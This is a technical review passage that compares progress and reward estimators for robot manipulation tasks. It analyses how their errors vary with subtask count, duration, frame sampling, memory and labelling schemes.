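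### Error against the number of subtasks

Cao and colleagues made the most direct comparison across task lengths, testing five estimators on five assembly tasks. They adapted Grana, SARM, SARM2 and RoboMeter using 15 labelled recordings of each task. The fifth estimator was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI. It was given the list of subtasks but no labelled examples, and it estimated progress one subtask at a time, as Grana does. The test set had 24 to 30 unseen recordings per task.

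Each cell shows the RMSE in subtasks, followed in brackets by the approximate error on the 0-to-1 scale, which is the RMSE divided by the number of subtasks.

| Task | Subtasks (up to) | GPT-6 | SARM | SARM2 | RoboMeter | Grana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.292 (0.097) | 0.361 (0.120) | 0.298 (0.099) | 0.186 (0.062) | 0.156 (0.052) |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.291 (0.032) | 0.541 (0.060) | 0.517 (0.057) | 0.520 (0.058) | 0.226 (0.025) |
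| Airplane | 9 | 0.451 (0.050) | 0.747 (0.083) | 0.498 (0.055) | 0.493 (0.055) | 0.308 (0.034) |
| Red car | 10 | 0.524 (0.052) | 1.124 (0.112) | 0.629 (0.063) | 0.658 (0.066) | 0.394 (0.039) |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 1.814 (0.101) | 0.404 (0.022) | 0.389 (0.022) | 0.319 (0.018) | 0.256 (0.014) |

The conversion is approximate because the subtask counts are maximums. If some recordings of the Pupgo car had fewer than 18 subtasks, dividing by 18 understates the error.

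The four adapted models do not get steadily worse as tasks get longer. Measured in subtasks, their errors are smallest on the circuit and larger on the three longer assemblies, which have nine or ten steps, but mostly fall again on the eighteen-step car, the longest task. SARM, SARM2 and RoboMeter have smaller errors on the car than on any of those three assemblies, and Grana has smaller errors on it than on two of them. Measured on the 0-to-1 scale, all four models have their smallest error on the car.

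Some of the rise in error between three and ten subtasks also comes from measuring error in subtasks. RoboMeter's error rose from 0.186 subtasks on the circuit to 0.658 on the red car, but as a share of the whole task it barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.066. This matches the fixed-share prediction. The same prediction gives an error of about 1.1 subtasks on the Pupgo car, but the measured error was 0.319.

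Tasks with the same number of subtasks can also differ in difficulty. The fire truck and airplane assemblies both have up to nine subtasks, but GPT-6's error was 55% larger on the airplane, SARM's 38% larger and Grana's 36% larger. SARM2 and RoboMeter did slightly better on the airplane.

Only GPT-6 appears to break down as tasks get longer. Its error is level from three subtasks up to the nine-subtask fire truck, rises on the airplane and red car, and reaches 1.81 subtasks on the eighteen-subtask car. From the shortest task to the longest, its error grows by a factor of 6.2, close to the factor of six expected if error were a fixed share of task length. The adapted models' error grows by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

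On all three tasks with nine or ten subtasks, GPT-6 had a smaller error than SARM, SARM2 and RoboMeter, without any labelled recordings. Its poor result on the Pupgo car therefore seems to come from a specific fault rather than general weakness. RMSE can't identify the fault, because very different faults can produce the same value. GPT-6 might have been nearly two subtasks off throughout, or right in 90% of the frames and almost six subtasks off in the rest. The second fault would be much easier to filter out.

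So the clearest sign of deterioration comes from the only model with no labelled data for the target task, on a single assembly. Grana was also tested without target data, and whether its error was larger on the longer task depends on the unit. On 50 held-out tasks outside the assembly set, including a star insertion with one subtask and a tube transfer with three, its RMSE was 0.180 on the 0-to-1 scale. On the red car, before any adaptation to that task, it was 1.38 subtasks, or 0.138 on the same scale. The error was therefore a smaller share of the whole task on the long assembly. But an error of 1.38 subtasks is enough for the estimate to place the robot on the wrong step, while 0.180 is less than a fifth of the star insertion's only subtask.

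All of these errors are too large to show that the estimators can resolve progress within a subtask on the two tasks that last three to five minutes, the airplane and the red car. They exceed 0.29 subtasks, roughly the error of an estimator that identifies the current subtask but not the progress within it. This is a rough standard because the annotated curve sits at zero during a failure, which would raise that estimator's error too. Still, an adapted model may identify roughly which step the robot is on in a long task but be of little help in telling whether the step is going well.

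### Error against duration

The number of subtasks depends on how someone divides the job, so it helps to look at duration too. In the SARM paper, Chen and colleagues compared estimators on folding a T-shirt and on moving dishes from a rack to a table. Human operators needed one to three minutes to take a crumpled shirt from a box, flatten it, fold it and put it in a corner. Chen and colleagues describe the dish task as the shorter one, but unloading eight dishes still took more than a minute and a half.

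The table gives each estimator's mean squared error on unseen human demonstrations, with progress measured from 0 to 1. All the demonstrations were successful, so the errors do not cover failed attempts by robots working autonomously.

| Estimator | T-shirt folding | Dish unloading |
|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| VICtoR | 0.079 | – |
| GVL | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| REDS | 0.036 | – |
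| LIV | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 0.013 |

Of the five estimators with a result on both tasks, SARM, GVL and LIV (which measures how closely an image matches the task description) had smaller errors on shirts, the longer task, than on dishes. ReWiND, which learns progress from elapsed time and adds rewound video to its training data, did about equally well on both. Only the Video-Language Critic was clearly worse on shirts. Its mean squared error there matches the 1/12, or 0.083, that an estimator would get by always answering 0.5 when progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1. GVL did slightly worse than this constant guess on dishes.

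Taking the square root of SARM's error gives its typical size, which is 0.095 on shirts and 0.114 on dishes. In the dataset with the simpler annotation, folding takes up 55% of the average episode and grabbing the shirt takes up 5%, so an error of 0.095 is about a sixth of the folding subtask and nearly twice the entire grabbing subtask.

These results count against a simple effect of duration, but the two tasks differ in other ways that could hide one. Chen and colleagues had 700 annotated shirt recordings and set aside 10% of them for testing. Unlike dishes, shirts are deformable, which should make the shirt task harder. But the dish recordings vary more in what has to be done, with different numbers of dishes, different rack positions and sometimes a handover from one arm to the other. Length may have made the shirt task harder to follow over time, while variety may have added even more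 difficulty to the shorter dish task.

Further evidence about duration comes from the policies that learn from an estimator. This is less direct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, built an estimator that needs one successful demonstration of the target task. It works as follows:

1. Cut the demonstration into overlapping clips of five frames, and give each clip a progress value equal to its position in time.
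2. Compare the robot's latest clip with all the clips from the demonstration and find the best match.
3. If the match is strong enough, take its progress value as the new estimate. Otherwise, keep the previous one.
4. Give the robot a reward of 1 if the estimate has passed its previous maximum, and 0 if it hasn't.

The team used these rewards to train policies on four short tasks from the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer, and on five tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of longer simulated tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. RARM gave the best overall results on both. On the short tasks, several competing estimators also produced useful policies, but more slowly. In a test on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks, however, policies trained with RARM succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 48.8% for RoboMeter, 45.1% for GVL and 36.7% for Robo-Dopamine. RARM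 still did best when the experimenters pushed the arm 20 centimetres off course mid-episode, although its success rate fell to 48.2%.

That looks like a length effect in the VLM-based estimators that RARM avoids, but the study reports policy success, not the error of any estimator. A robot exploring at random may solve a short task by chance, so a poor progress estimate does limited harm. It almost never completes a long task that way and has to rely on the estimate. The same estimator errors could therefore reduce success more on a long task. The two sets of tasks also differ in their simulator and cameras, and on LIBERO the team started training episodes from intermediate points of a demonstration, which makes the later parts of a long task easier to reach. One of the five tasks in the long set is just picking up a book and putting it in a caddy, so the set isn't uniformly long.

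The real-robot results allow a finer comparison because they include the episode length for each task. All the policies started from π0, an existing robot policy, and trained for 90 attempts. The columns show successes out of 30.

| Task | Episode length | Before training | Success-or-failure reward | RoboMeter reward | RARM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 8.75 s | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
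| Pick up an eraser | 10 s | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 15 s | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 50 s | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RoboMeter's reward did slightly better than the plain success-or-failure reward on the folding task but far worse on the 15-second handover, even though the fold takes three times as long. If RoboMeter's estimates got worse with duration, its reward should have compared worst on the fold. Progress on the handover may be harder to estimate from images because both arms must coordinate around one object, and releasing it too early drops it. RARM did as well on the 50-second task as on the 10-second one.

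Yang and colleagues also compared one successful and one failed attempt at the folding task, counting how often each estimator reached a new maximum. The VLM-based estimators gave their rewards early in the successful attempt, leaving little for the later folds. By the same count, GVL gave the failed attempt 97% as much reward as the successful one, while RARM gave it 50%. An estimate that peaks early has lost resolution in the last part of a long task, where it would be most useful. However, the comparison covers only one pair of recordings and includes no shorter task. RARM has a different weakness on long tasks. Yang and colleagues expect it to have difficulty when a task repeats a step, because the same scene then matches several points in the demonstration.

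### What changes along with length

These studies use "long" to mean different things. Yang and colleagues call a 15-second handover long-horizon, while Cao and colleagues' robots take three to five minutes on the airplane task. An estimator that works on every long task in one paper could therefore fail on every long task in another. Tasks of the same duration can also have different numbers of subtasks. A robot can spend a minute on one difficult insertion or on six easy placements.

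The amount of labelled data for the target task affects how difficult a long task appears. With 15 recordings, SARM's error was 50% larger on the red car than on the airplane. When Cao and colleagues used 100, that gap shrank to 11%, and SARM2's fell from 26% to 2%. Someone who saw only the 15-recording results might have attributed the gap to the red car's extra step. But Grana's gap barely changed, going from 28% to 22%, and the gap for a version without pretraining on other tasks grew from 31% to 43%.

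Giving each task the same number of recordings can also favour long tasks. Fifteen recordings of an eighteen-step assembly contain up to 270 labelled subtasks, while fifteen of the circuit contain at most 45. If many of the steps involve similar motions, a model gets far more practice on the long task. This might be why the adapted models did so well on the Pupgo car and GPT-6, which had no such practice, did so badly.

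Detailed instructions may also matter more for long tasks, because "open the drawer" describes the whole job while "make coffee" leaves out most of the steps. *Robometer* (2026) gives an example in which a robot has to pick up a coffee pod, close a lid and place a cup. The progress estimate tended to stall and sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose throughout when it was detailed. The video was the same length both times, so a test that gives every task a one-line description would penalise long tasks for a reason unrelated to memory or resolution.

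The kind of step matters too. *ProgressCompass* (2026) measures error at the end of each subtask, where the correct value is the percentage of subtasks completed. Its estimator normally checks whether a subtask is finished against a description of the expected change. Removing that description from the check doubled the average error from 8.6 to 17.2 points. The error tripled on Recurrence tasks and rose least on Sequence tasks, whose steps end in a visible action. A ten-step task may therefore be easier to follow than a three-step task if the ends of its steps are easier to see.

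Finally, frames from longer videos are usually spaced further apart. GVL's 30 frames are two seconds apart in a one-minute episode and ten seconds apart in a five-minute one. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) describes a similar procedure for its comparison models, which get 32 or 16 evenly spaced frames when the full video is too long for them. If accuracy drops on these longer videos, the cause could be the task itself or the wider gaps between frames.

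### How a test could isolate length

Some newer benchmarks come closer. *EgoTSR++* (2026) asks models to judge which of two images is nearer the goal, and uses the same metrics for images from nearby moments and images separated by several subtasks. This separates two skills that a single progress score combines: noticing a small change, such as a new contact, and placing a scene within a long procedure. But the benchmark varies the distance between the images, not the length of the task, and the distant pairs come with an outline of the subtasks for context. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) introduces LOOM, a benchmark of 19,618 frames from long tasks with human-checked progress values. An average over these frames can rank estimators on long tasks, but finding a trend with task length would require sorting the errors by length, and the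 confounders above would remain.

A controlled test could reuse existing recordings of the airplane assembly. The estimator would judge progress twice on the same frames of the seventh step, where the robot inserts a screw. In one condition, it would be told that inserting the screw is the whole task. In the other, it would get the full list of nine subtasks. Because the robot, camera, contact and frames are identical, any difference in the error, counted in subtasks, would come from having to place the step within a longer task. A third condition could add footage of the six earlier steps to test whether a longer history helps or hurts.

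Testing adaptation would need new recordings. A laboratory could build assemblies with 3, 6, 12 and 24 steps from the same parts, with the same robot and camera, and vary duration separately by running the robot at different speeds. It would have to keep the interval between frames fixed in one set of runs and the number of frames fixed in another. It would also have to fix the number of labelled examples per step in one comparison and the total number of labelled steps in another, because both can't stay constant as the task grows. The parts should differ from step to step in some assemblies and repeat in others, since otherwise longer tasks would also be more repetitive.

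The results would be much easier to interpret if they separated the error in identifying subtasks from the error in estimating progress within correctly identified ones. If only the identification error grew with the number of steps, a better list of subtasks or a longer memory might be enough to fix it. If the error within each subtask also grew, the estimator would be losing detail that it can capture on short tasks.

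## How much of a long episode does the estimator see?

A five-minute recording from three cameras at 30 frames per second contains 27,000 images. Estimators use a tiny fraction of these for each estimate, and they differ mainly in which images they keep.

One common design spreads a fixed number of frames over the episode. *Robometer* uses eight, always including the episode's first frame and the current one, and selects a new set from the longer video to score a later moment. The other common design uses frames from a short window around the current moment. Chen and colleagues give SARM2 six frames taken one second apart, plus the episode's first frame for reference.

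These limits are meant to prevent shortcuts as well as save computation. Robometer, which learns partly by comparing pairs of videos, fixes the number of frames so that the model cannot use a video's length as a sign of its quality. SARM (Chen et al.) gives only the first frame an explicit position marker, so that the model cannot estimate progress simply from a frame's position in the sequence.

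Some estimators fit neither design. The one in *ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) receives only the current images and joint positions. The reward model in *RoboLongR* (2026) passes the observations through a small recurrent network, whose internal state starts at zero and carries a summary of the episode forward.

| Estimator | Visual input for one estimate | Part of the episode covered | Frames from after the scored moment? |
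|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | 30 shuffled frames | all of it | yes |
| Robometer | 8 frames | from the start to the present | no |
| TOPReward | the video so far | from the start to the present | only for rescaling the scores |
| SARM | 8 frames, 30 recorded frames apart, plus the first frame | a short window | no |
| SARM2 | 6 frames, 1 second apart, plus the first frame | about 6 seconds | no |
| Grana | 8 timesteps from 4 cameras | a window around the scored moment | possibly |
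| ViVa | current images only | the present | no |
| RoboLongR | current images plus a recurrent state | from the start to the present | no |

The number of frames an estimator uses for each estimate is separate from the number of estimates it produces. GVL returns one percentage for each of its 30 frames, so it cannot score the moments between them. Robometer can score every frame of a long video, but it uses eight images for each score.

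### Events that fall between frames

Thirty frames are 0.5 seconds apart in a 15-second episode and 10 seconds apart in a five-minute one. If a slip lasts d seconds and the frames are Δ seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows the slip is

min(1, d/Δ)

assuming the slip is equally likely to start at any point between two frames. A three-second slip is therefore certain to appear in the short episode and has a 30% chance of appearing in the long one. The table extends the calculation to eight frames with one fixed at each end, which leaves seven gaps.

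| Episode length | Gap with 30 frames | Chance of showing a 3-second slip | Gap with 8 frames | Chance of showing a 3-second slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 0.5 s | 100% | 2.1 s | 100% |
| 1 min | 2 s | 100% | 8.6 s | 35% |
| 3 min | 6 s | 50% | 26 s | 12% |
| 5 min | 10 s | 30% | 43 s | 7% |

An estimator would need about 100 evenly spaced frames from a five-minute episode to guarantee that at least one shows a three-second slip. Even then, a single frame can show that a screw is lying on the table but not when it fell. In the dropped-screw example from Cao and colleagues, 19 seconds pass between the drop and the start of the recovery, so sampling a frame every 10 seconds would always capture at least one in between. But those frames would only locate the drop to within 10 seconds, and a policy trained on the estimates could not learn which actions in those 10 seconds caused it.

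The calculation applies differently to Robometer because its input always includes the current frame. If an engineer queries it during the slip, that frame shows the slip and the estimate can fall at the right moment. Later queries can miss the slip because of the gaps between sampled frames. Four minutes into an episode, the frames are about 34 seconds apart and have a 9% chance of including any particular three-second slip. Missing the slip does not harm the estimated level if the robot has already repaired the damage, but it matters if the slip caused damage that the current frame does not show.

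A small frame budget does less damage on long assemblies than the table suggests, probably because a half-built object shows which parts are already on. Eight frames can cover at most eight of the Pupgo car's eighteen subtasks, so at least ten contribute no frame. Yet the adapted Robometer had an error of only 0.319 subtasks on that car. If it kept its usual eight frames, it must have got most of its information from the visible state of the car.

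Limited visual input also doesn't explain GPT-6's poor result on the same car. Cao and colleagues gave it eight timesteps from four cameras per call, as much as they gave Grana, which was far more accurate.

Feeding in the entire video creates its own problems. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* compares full videos with short snippets on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video. Training on full videos was inefficient because they were very long and varied too much in length to batch easily. According to the paper, snippets also keep the model's attention from scattering over a long sequence. In the SARM paper, Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the poor scaling of many VLM-based estimators to processing every trajectory from its first frame.

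### When progress depends on what happened earlier

A short window avoids the widening gaps but loses the earlier part of the episode. Suppose a robot is clearing plates from a table into a deep bin, and four plates remain. It has done 20% of the job if it started with five plates and 60% if it started with ten, but the last six seconds of video look the same in both cases.

Including the first frame solves this problem because it shows how many plates there were at the start. This form of memory adds only one image to the input, and it works whenever comparing that image with the current one shows what has changed. It does not help when a repeated action, such as wiping a table that already looks clean, leaves no visible trace.

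The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Assume a task consists of n identical cycles, and the estimator knows exactly how far the robot is through the current cycle but has no information about which cycle it is. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average over all the cycles, and its RMSE is

√((n² − 1)/12)

measured in cycles. That is 0.5 for two cycles, 1.4 for five and 2.9 for ten. Better training cannot reduce this error, because the missing information is not in the input. Unlike most of the trends with task length so far, this one follows directly from length, provided the added length consists of repetition.

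SARM2's results show how much the visible scene can help an estimator tell repeated cycles apart. Three of the five tasks in its simpler test set repeat a cycle: putting plates in a bin, putting plates in a rack (usually 5 to 10 insertions per episode) and pulling plugs from a power strip. An estimator that could not distinguish the cycles would have a mean squared error of at least 0.07 on a task with three or more cycles. If the five tasks count equally, those three alone would bring the average error above 0.04. SARM2's average on unseen demonstrations was 0.006.

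So SARM2 must have been able to distinguish early cycles from late ones, presumably using the first frame and the plates and plugs still in view. Its subtask recognition could not have provided the count, because it identifies only the type of action, such as "insert", and not which repetition it is. The test does not include tasks where the scene looks the same after every cycle, and a six-second window should fail on those.

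### What memory adds

A model that carries information forward could count cycles even when nothing in the scene changes. RoboLongR carries information forward in a recurrent state, which summarises the whole episode in a fixed amount of memory, so the computation for each new estimate does not have to grow with the length of the video. The model does not receive subtask labels as input, so the recurrent state alone has to represent the robot's place in the task. A drawback is that a state that starts at zero and changes with every observation can also learn to measure elapsed time.

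The estimator in *Recurrent Reasoning* reads one short snippet of video at a time, along with its earlier written reasoning about the task, which serves as its memory. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for making its estimate more accurate than on the previous turn. Removing this reward raised the mean absolute error from 2.19 to 2.42, about 10%, and lowered accuracy at judging completion from 98.8% to 97.8%. These differences show the value of training the model to revise its estimate, but not how much worse it would do without the written history.

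An ablation in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) comes closer to isolating the value of past frames. The full model receives the initial frame, a video of the attempt and the current frame. With the current frame alone, the average error was 59.5 percentage points, which the paper attributes to too little context in a single image.

If true progress is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, always predicting 50% gives an average error of 25 points, and always predicting 0% gives 50. The version with one image did worse than both, so missing context alone cannot explain its error. Something else probably went wrong, such as a systematic bias when the video is absent.

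On the shorter AgiBot tasks, some combinations of two inputs did about as well as all three, but on the long-horizon Behavior dataset, all three together did clearly better and reduced the error to 22.7 points. This supports the idea that long tasks need more context. However, that error is only slightly better than the error from always answering 50%, so the added context was far from enough to solve the problem.

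### What prediction adds

ViVa, by contrast, receives only the current images from three cameras and the robot's current joint positions. Lv and colleagues adapted it from Wan2.2, a video generation model, to output both a progress value for the present and the robot's joint positions 50 steps ahead. Predicting motion is meant to force the model to represent where the current action is heading, so that it can distinguish a grasp about to fail from one about to succeed.

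The team tested it on three tasks with time limits of four to five minutes, using 50 unseen episodes of each. They compared it with GVL, TOPReward and a VLM-based value model that follows the *π*0.6* design. They marked milestones and errors in the recordings, and counted an event as detected if the average estimate moved in the right direction afterwards.

| Measure | Estimator | Shirt folding | Box packaging | Paper roll |
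|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | GVL | 0.263 | −0.114 | −0.096 |
| Rank correlation | TOPReward | 0.090 | 0.499 | 0.241 |
| Rank correlation | *π*0.6* design | 0.720 | 0.945 | 0.936 |
| Rank correlation | ViVa | 0.982 | 0.850 | 0.948 |
| Milestones detected | *π*0.6* design | 40.7% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Milestones detected | ViVa | 99.0% | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Errors detected | *π*0.6* design | 50.0% | 50.6% | 66.7% |
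| Errors detected | ViVa | 100% | 61.2% | 77.8% |

ViVa's rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 show that an estimator can order most of a multi-minute task without past frames. A shirt looks different when it is flat, half folded or back in its basket, so these tasks are a weak test of how an estimator handles repeated actions, which make history necessary.

Lv and colleagues attribute the low scores of GVL and TOPReward partly to querying the VLM at sparse intervals. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of sparse querying from that of training, because ViVa and the *π*0.6*-style model learned from about 20 hours of demonstrations of these tasks, while GVL and TOPReward had no such training.

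The error-detection rates are weaker evidence than they look. An estimate that moved at random would be right half the time, so the *π*0.6*-style model did no better than chance on shirts and boxes. The rates also appear to be based on few errors. Every error-detection rate Lv and colleagues report for shirt folding is 0, 0.5 or 1, including in the ablations, and the tabulated rates for the paper roll are all multiples of one ninth. If there were nine errors in the paper-roll test, ViVa detected seven and its competitor six.

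Removing ViVa's parts one at a time showed that prediction helped on some tasks and measures but not others. Without predicting future joint positions, ViVa's error-detection rate fell from 77.8% to 44.4% on the paper roll and from 61.2% to 52.7% on boxes, but did not change on shirts. On boxes, the version without prediction detected slightly more milestones (77.8% against 73.3%). Predicting future images as well as joint positions made the progress estimates less accurate, perhaps because generating an image is much harder and dominates the training.

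How far ahead the model predicted also mattered. On shirts, it detected no errors when it predicted 10 steps ahead, all of them at 50 steps and half at 75. There seem to be few errors, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Lv and colleagues also used both value models to train policies for the three tasks. Average success was 80% with ViVa and 63.3% with the VLM-based model.

### Few tests vary the frames alone

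The simplest test of whether sparse frames cause poor estimates on long tasks would be to vary the number or spacing of frames and keep everything else fixed, but such ablations are rare. Chen and colleagues tried different frame counts and gaps for SARM, whose final version uses eight recent frames with a gap of 30, but they did not repeat the test for SARM2's six-second window. ViVa's ablation varies how far ahead the model predicts but keeps the amount of input fixed.

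The clearest measurements of how history length affects performance come from policies rather than estimators. *Long-WAM* (2026) tests a robot policy with varying amounts of past video. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, adding 2.4 seconds of history raised success from 94.5% to 99.5%. On a second benchmark, GR-1, the policy benefited from much more history, reaching 78.7% success before falling to 75.2% with a 38.4-second window.

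The average training episode lasted only 12.1 seconds, so 80.4% of the frames in the longest window were padding. That drop therefore does not show that too much history is itself harmful. Any estimator with a long window could have the same padding problem if most of its training data comes from short tasks.

### Offline and online scoring

An engineer scoring recorded data can let the estimator use frames from after the moment being scored, which makes many judgments easier. A screw may look properly placed in its hole when the gripper opens, then fall out two seconds later. An offline estimator can use those two seconds to correct its score for the moment of release.

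GVL requires the entire episode, and Grana's window may include frames later than the one being scored. Using later frames is legitimate when scoring recorded attempts offline, as Cao and colleagues did when they used Grana to train policies. But a live monitor with the same model may have larger errors than those reported for Grana. It could wait a few seconds for the missing frames, which would be acceptable for flagging a stalled robot but not for stopping a bad grasp.

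Robometer works online because each estimate depends only on current and earlier frames. TOPReward's raw score also works online, since Chen and colleagues compute it from the video up to the current moment.

Cao and colleagues ran a smaller Grana model live on a toy tractor assembly. It scored the camera stream at regular intervals and turned on a slower planner when progress stalled or the robot seemed to skip a subtask. To avoid reacting to one bad estimate, the system accepted a change of subtask only after several consecutive estimates agreed, which slowed its response.

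With planning on, the policy generated four possible actions and a 1.6-second predicted video of each, and Grana scored the last frame of each video. These predicted frames replaced the later frames available offline. The robot completed nine of ten assemblies with planning and two of ten without it. So even a somewhat noisy online estimate can be useful, though the test does not separate Grana's contribution from the policy's ability to predict good alternatives.

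### The price of denser queries

Querying an estimator more often reduces the chance that an event falls between two estimates, but the time each estimate takes depends heavily on the model. Cao and colleagues measured the time for one complete estimate in September 2026. GPT-6 took 41.55 seconds, with 29.00 seconds to choose the subtask and 12.55 seconds to estimate progress within it. Grana, which has 4 billion parameters, took 0.16 seconds for both steps on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and 0.45 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer card.

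The next table works this out for a 340-second recording. Cao and colleagues estimated the $38 fee for GPT-6, and the other values are calculated from their figures. The times assume that each query starts after the previous one ends.

| Estimates per second | Number of queries | GPT-6 time | GPT-6 fee | Grana time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 3.9 hours | $38 | 53 seconds |
| 30 | 10,200 | 118 hours | $1,142 | 27 minutes |

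The higher frame rate can be necessary. When Cao and colleagues used progress to weight a policy's training data, they compared adjacent frames at 30 frames per second. An engineer could score one frame per second and interpolate, but the interpolated values would contain no information about what happened within each second.

Running queries in parallel would make offline scoring faster without changing the fee, but in live use the delay before each answer would remain. A robot that waited for each GPT-6 estimate before requesting the next would have a 7% chance of querying during a three-second slip, and even then the answer would arrive more than half a minute after the slip ended. Using GPT-6 only to choose the subtask, and Grana to estimate progress within it, would still take over 29 seconds per query and cost about $20 per recording.

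Grana has no fee per query, but it needs a graphics processor with up to 10 gigabytes of free memory, and the comparison leaves out that cost. It also needs labelled recordings to reach its best accuracy. With 15 labelled recordings per task, it was more accurate than GPT-6 on all five assembly tasks, so a laboratory that expects to score thousands of attempts at the same task has little reason to pay for GPT-6. ViVa runs at a similar speed, taking 0.18 seconds per frame.

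## What happens to the estimate where one subtask ends and the next begins?

More frames can't help an estimator whose training labels contradict each other. Elapsed-time labels set progress equal to the share of the episode that has passed. They need no annotators and do little harm on a short task of steady length, such as picking up a cup, but they fail on T-shirt folding because the time needed to flatten a crumpled shirt varies so much. While developing SARM, Chen and colleagues found that the same flattened shirt could have a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

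For example, one operator might flatten the shirt in 12 seconds and take another 48 to fold it and put it away, which gives the flat shirt a label of 0.2. Another might spend 144 seconds flattening and 36 on the rest, which gives the flat shirt a label of 0.8. If the labels for a flat shirt are spread evenly over that range and the images don't show which kind of episode this is, a model's best estimate is 0.5, with an RMSE of 0.17 that more training data won't reduce.

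### How SARM repairs the labels

SARM gives each subtask boundary a fixed progress value. Annotators mark where each subtask starts and ends in the video. In SARM's formula, P(k−1) + α(k) × τ, the share α(k) is the average of L(i,k)/T(i) over all demonstrations, where L(i,k) is the length of subtask k in demonstration i and T(i) is the length of the whole demonstration. Local progress τ is assumed to rise evenly within a subtask, so at frame t of a subtask that runs from frame s to frame e, τ = (t − s)/(e − s).

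These are the shares, and the boundary values they add up to, in the larger of the two shirt datasets:

| Subtask | Average share of time | Progress at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

A shirt that has just been flattened now gets a progress value of 0.35 in every demonstration. The other dataset has different recordings and divides the job into eight subtasks, but flattening also ends at 0.35 there, and folding ends at 0.89.

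Between boundaries, the label still depends on elapsed time. If an operator pauses halfway through folding, the label keeps rising, so the labels for two identical half-folded shirts could in principle differ by almost 0.55. The eight-subtask version splits folding into five motions, which leaves flattening as the largest subtask, at 26%. Shorter subtasks therefore limit the noise more tightly but require more annotation.

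Chen and colleagues also trained SARM on each dataset separately, but their results can't show whether finer labels help. The model with eight-subtask labels had the larger mean squared error (0.027 against 0.013), but they trained it on a smaller dataset and tested each model on held-out recordings from the other dataset.

SARM uses the same formula to score new video. Its classifier picks the most likely subtask, and the local-progress model receives that choice along with the images and joint positions.

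SARM's mean squared error on shirts was about half of ReWiND's. Some of that gap may come from the test, because the reference curve uses SARM's definition of progress, while ReWiND learned from elapsed time.

With the shares in the table, an estimator that always identified the subtask correctly but returned only its midpoint would have a mean squared error of about 0.015. SARM's error is only slightly lower, so most of its accuracy could come from recognising the subtask.

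### Curves that rise in steps

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, use the subtask number itself as the training reward. They wanted to correct earlier reward models that, on a furniture-assembly task, gave too much credit for picking up a table leg and too little for inserting and tightening it. Their method, REDS, trains on three objectives:

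- The reward should correlate with the subtask number.
- A later frame of an expert demonstration should score higher than an earlier one by at least a set margin.
- The representation of a video clip should lie close to that of the text describing its subtask.

The subtask number rises in steps, so the first objective favours an estimate that stays flat within each subtask and jumps at the boundary. It does so only weakly, because a smooth ramp over five equal subtasks has a correlation of 0.98 with the stepped signal. The second objective favours an estimate that rises within each subtask. In Chen and colleagues' shirt test, REDS's curve still stayed mostly step-shaped.

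Flat steps don't fully explain REDS's mean squared error of 0.036, which is more than twice that of the midpoint estimator. REDS may also have picked the wrong subtask, or spaced its steps evenly although the reference curve gives folding more than half the scale. REDS identifies the subtask by choosing the description closest to the video, which Chen and colleagues consider unreliable when descriptions have similar meanings. Their own eight-subtask list contains "grab near side and fold" and "grab far side and fold", which would be easy to confuse.

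The estimate can rise in steps even without subtask labels. *GORDON* (2026) represents a scene by its objects and their spatial relations, and learns a distance to the goal. On long tasks the resulting reward is step-shaped, and the method uses the steps to find subtask boundaries before training a separate reward for each subtask. A step-shaped curve can therefore be useful for locating boundaries while giving little information about progress between them.

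### Detecting the subtask from objects

Hung, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VICtoR*, use the state of the objects to decide which stage the robot has reached. Their example is moving a block into a closed drawer, where earlier models could reward the robot for moving the block while the drawer was still shut. VICtoR works as follows:

1. The language model GPT-4 divides the task into stages and lists the object states and robot motions that belong to each.
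2. An object detector crops each object out of the image, and a classifier identifies its state, such as an open or closed drawer.
3. VICtoR selects a stage only if every object state matches that stage's list.
4. Within the stage, it picks the motion whose description best matches the image, and uses a second similarity score as progress on that motion.

VICtoR calculates its whole-task score by adding the progress on the current motion to a fixed amount for each earlier motion. In a task with a drawer and a block, the robot stays in the first stage while the drawer is closed, wherever it moves the block. VICtoR learns from videos of single motions, so it needs no demonstrations of the full task.

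VICtoR's weak point is that it assumes the robot is in the first stage whenever the object states match no stage. A single misread object late in a long task could therefore send the estimate back to the start until the classifier reads the object correctly. In Chen and colleagues' shirt test, VICtoR classified none of 12 successful robot attempts as successes. The fallback rule might be responsible, especially since "flattened" is harder to define than "closed", but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

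### A shared vocabulary of actions

SARM needs new annotations and a new classifier for each task. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues built SARM2 around 21 action primitives, such as pick, insert, sweep and fold. These primitives made up more than 90% of the 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks, and a 22nd class covers everything else.

The classifier's choice of primitive affects the progress estimate because the progress model takes it as an input and uses it to select which of eight gates processes the frame. Each gate is a small network that sends the frame to two of ten specialist networks. The progress model still has to infer from the scene which repetition of an action the robot has reached.

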